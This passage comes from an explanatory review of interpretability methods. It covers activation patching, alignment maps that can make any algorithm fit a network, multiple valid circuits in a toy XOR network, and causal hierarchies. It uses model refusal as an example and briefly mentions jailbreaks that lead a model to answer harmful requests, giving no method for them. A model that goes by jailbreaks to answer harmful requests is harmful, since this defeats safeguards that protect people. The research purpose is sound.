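The claim that the network ordinarily works this way needs more evidence. If patching a direction has an effect but patching the whole component containing it has none, the experimenter should suspect a dormant path. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and checking which earlier components write to the direction and which later ones read it. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence that later layers can read, and checking for units that become active only after the patch. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that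 circuit studies should describe the whole ablation procedure, not only the replacement value, and report the spread across prompts as well as the average.

Requiring every patched state to be natural would be too strict. If two features always occur together in a model's inputs, no natural state separates them, so a patch that changes only one must create a new combination. Where possible, a better remedy is to collect inputs in which one feature occurs without the other and check whether the network reaches similar states without intervention. This also matters for generalisation, because a path that is inactive on familiar prompts may become active on unfamiliar ones.

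## When several causal accounts fit the same network

More than one causal account of a network can pass every patching test. Even when distributed alignment search finds a rotation of the activations that fits one algorithm, a different rotation or a more flexible transformation may fit another algorithm equally well. In that case, the test doesn't determine which algorithm the network follows.

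### A map that makes any algorithm fit

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the transformation, which they call an alignment map. This reversible map turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. To patch a variable, researchers convert the activations from two runs, copy the variable's coordinates from one run to the other, and convert the result back. Most researchers use linear maps such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones.

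Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues prove, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations produces that answer.
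4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers patches whose values come from real inputs or from other such patches, which are the patches that researchers use in practice.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1, and one of its layers has two neurons. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, then choose an alignment map that turns the layer's state on input 1 into (1, 1), its state on input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can work out any variable of any algorithm from it.

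Take an algorithm that stores x₁ in a variable V and then computes "V and x₂". Assign V to the first coordinate and test it:

1. Let the base input be (0, 1), which is number 2, and the second input (1, 0), which is number 3.
2. Copy the first coordinate from the second run into the base run. The result is (3, 2), which no input produces.
3. According to the algorithm, V is now 1 and x₂ is still 1, so the output should be True.
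4. Convert (3, 2) back into activations. We are free to decide what (3, 2) stands for, so we pick unused activations that make the later layers output True.

Doing the same for the other 11 mismatched pairs gives a perfect score. A rival algorithm works out the whole answer early and stores it in V. The answer for (1, 0) is False, so this algorithm predicts False for the same patch. To make this algorithm fit the network, we pick activations for (3, 2) that produce False.

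The map is a lookup table that holds the algorithm's answers. The network only has to distinguish the inputs and be able to produce each answer. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer and relies on patched states that the network never reaches in ordinary runs.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be found by training. So Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of varying flexibility, from linear ones to reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

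One study tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the indirect object task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, although an untrained model cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect score from the start. With a linear map, the score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task.

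These untrained models don't meet the fifth condition, but that condition matters only for patches between identical inputs. Such a patch doesn't change the network's answer, whether it is right or wrong. A patch between different inputs can create a new state, and the map can then supply the answer.

They used small networks for their other main task, in which there are two pairs of objects and the answer depends on whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, scores fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate variables were easier to find in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with a flexible map. Even untrained networks scored over 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

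Not every algorithm could be fitted in practice. One algorithm, which only copies the first object and leaves the rest of the computation for later, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the networks seemed to retain the information.

The flexible maps also failed on the indirect object task when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. They generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

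### What would justify a linear map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't serve as a look-up table in the same way. Its values on a few independent states determine its values on all their combinations, so we couldn't choose a separate meaning for the state (3, 2).

The usual justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. The design of transformers gives the hypothesis some support, because attention heads and MLP layers begin by multiplying the (normalised) residual stream by a matrix, so they can read a variable stored along a direction in one step. Some apparent counterexamples are also compatible with linear maps. For example, some models place the days of the week on a circle, and a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it.

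Other information may have a form that no linear map can isolate, and causal abstraction can't test for this if it assumes linearity from the outset. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that the linear map's score rose with the Pythia model's ability, but say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Requiring linearity doesn't fully prevent misleading results, since Makelov and colleagues found a single direction with a strong effect in a GPT-2 layer whose weights they had randomised.

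Researchers had a similar debate about probing classifiers, because a sufficiently complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Their results suggest two easy checks for any map: fitting it to an untrained copy of the network, and testing it on names or objects not used to fit it.

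### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Several accounts can fit a network even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

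In one search, they found circuits first and then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate. In the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its variables.

| What they searched for | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | each neuron's activations match the values of a logic gate | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
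| Places for the variables of two chosen algorithms | interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent | 159 |

A neuron can match several gates because its activations vary by degree, while a gate's output has only two values. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron is an "or" gate if we count anything above 0.5 as true, and an "and" gate if we count only values above 1.5.

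As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

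These counts overstate how much the accounts disagree. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the algorithms that passed, and there are four. Two of them are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Two of the algorithms are the same except that "true" and "false" are swapped at the intermediate steps, and the same neurons hold their variables. The remaining two differ from each other in the same way, and differ from the first pair only by adding a redundant check that at least one input is true. The disagreement about which neuron holds "A or B" is harder to dismiss, because two different neurons each pass the test for it.

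Stricter tests can rule out some of the candidates. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post, compares circuits in another toy network. Several circuits scored perfectly when the researchers patched each circuit itself. When they instead patched everything outside the circuit, one set of neurons scored best, but the several ways of connecting those neurons all scored the same.

### Three kinds of causal question

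Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because the evidence supports only a weaker claim than the one made. They sort questions by the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy and illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
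| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal on the prompts tested. |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this harmful prompt. Would a certain change to its activations have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this run. |

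Evidence from one level does not by itself establish a claim at a higher level. If an intervention raises the refusal rate, the researcher has not necessarily found the only refusal mechanism, and the intervention may not work on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to make a claim precise by naming its estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For the claim that a layer's activations cause refusal, the estimand might be the refusal rate after setting those activations to a chosen value. Suppose a researcher knows only that the activations predict refusal. The activations may cause refusal, or an earlier layer may influence both by separate routes. These two hypotheses belong to the same equivalence class, meaning that the available evidence can't distinguish them.

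An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. The refusal rate after the intervention is not identifiable from correlations alone, because overwriting the layer would change refusal under one hypothesis but not the other. Running the intervention gives the rate, but it does not determine which algorithm the network follows. Even a much more thorough search of the XOR network left an equivalence class of 45,543 interpretations.

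In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely.

### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

One can rerun a network on the same prompt with any activation changed. The second run shows exactly what the network would have output, provided that one also reuses the same random numbers if the model samples its words. This seems to contradict Joshi and colleagues, who say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

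The conflict mostly disappears once we distinguish raw activations from concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the model refuses whenever a is above 0.5. In all of a researcher's prompts, the harmful requests mention weapons and the harmless ones don't. The layer's state (a, b) is (1, 1) for the harmful prompts and (0, 0) for the harmless ones.

A jailbreak then gets the model to answer a harmful request, with the layer at (0, 0). Would the model have refused if it had registered the request as harmful?

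- If a represents harmfulness, we set a to 1. The state becomes (1, 0) and the model refuses.
- If b represents harmfulness, we set b to 1. The state becomes (0, 1) and the model still answers.

Both reruns are exact, but we don't know which one corresponds to "registering the request as harmful", because a and b always change together in the collected prompts.

Controlled supervision would provide prompts in which harmfulness and the mention of weapons vary separately. If harmful requests that don't mention weapons give (a, b) = (1, 0), and harmless questions about weapons give (0, 1), then a tracks harmfulness, b tracks weapons, and the answer to the counterfactual question is yes.

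Causal representation learning, the field that Joshi and colleagues draw on, studies what kinds of variation make such concepts recoverable. One of its methods, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of examples that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

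The claim that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable is too strong for raw activations. One of the paper's examples is whether ablating certain components would have changed the output on a particular prompt, which a researcher can check with one extra run. The researcher must specify what stays fixed. Because of self-repair, letting later components recompute may give a different answer from holding them at their original values, but the researcher can compute both. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual in a transformer.

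Exact answers about one prompt also don't necessarily hold for others. Predicting what the same change would do on other prompts requires a model of how the network works, so the choice between competing accounts matters again.

### Determinism and the choice of variables

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* raises a more basic objection, that standard causal graphs suit neural networks poorly. The arrows in such a graph imply which variables are statistically independent once we know others. A graph is faithful if the data contain no further independences. But each activation in a neural network is a deterministic function of earlier ones, which creates many further independences, so the graph is not faithful.

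Suppose neurons a and b both copy the input x, so the graph has an arrow from x to a and another from x to b. Once we know a, we also know x, so observing x doesn't help us predict b any better. The data would look the same if b copied a instead of x, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two graphs.

Several causal accounts can fit the same recorded activations, which is a serious problem for methods that infer causes from those recordings. It matters much less for patching, because the researcher can overwrite one activation and see whether another changes. The architecture also fixes the low-level graph, so researchers don't have to infer it from data.

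The post's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a structural causal model starts from a list of variables, but the meaningful units in a language model are unknown and may be spread over many neurons. The alignment maps in the theorem and the choice between a and b are both examples of this problem. The post points to newer frameworks, such as causal spaces, which define effects on events or subspaces without first dividing the system into variables. It does not apply them to its own toy network, and it is unclear how much they would help, because someone would still have to decide which subspace corresponds to harmfulness.

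### Whether usefulness is enough

Méloux and colleagues consider, but don't commit to, the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it can be used to predict or control behaviour. They compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. For those who want a unique explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every state of the network and justifying the omission of any component. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since an explanation with one extra neuron is not obviously wrong.

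Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a similar position and would judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would also pass the test but fail in real use. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that stopped working under distribution shift.

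This reply is right about claims that go beyond the test, but it does not show that identifiability is the best protection. A pragmatist can also test on shifted data when it is available. Identifiability results also depend on assumptions, such as that the relevant concepts varied separately, which may be just as hard to check. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their framework predicts failures in advance.

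How much it matters that an explanation is unique depends on how someone plans to use it. All the valid interpretations of the XOR network agree on the four inputs, so choosing the wrong one does no harm unless someone alters the network. Forecasts can also be useful without a causal account, as with the attention patterns in the bracket-classifying models. But a developer who uses an explanation of refusal to predict the effect of untested jailbreaks needs evidence against rival explanations that lead to different predictions.

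Joshi and colleagues similarly propose matching the strength of identification to the task. A linear classifier that separates two classes of activations works equally well after any reversible linear remixing of the coordinates, because one can adjust its weights to compensate. Steering a model may require only the right group of coordinates for a family of related concepts. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else the model represents.
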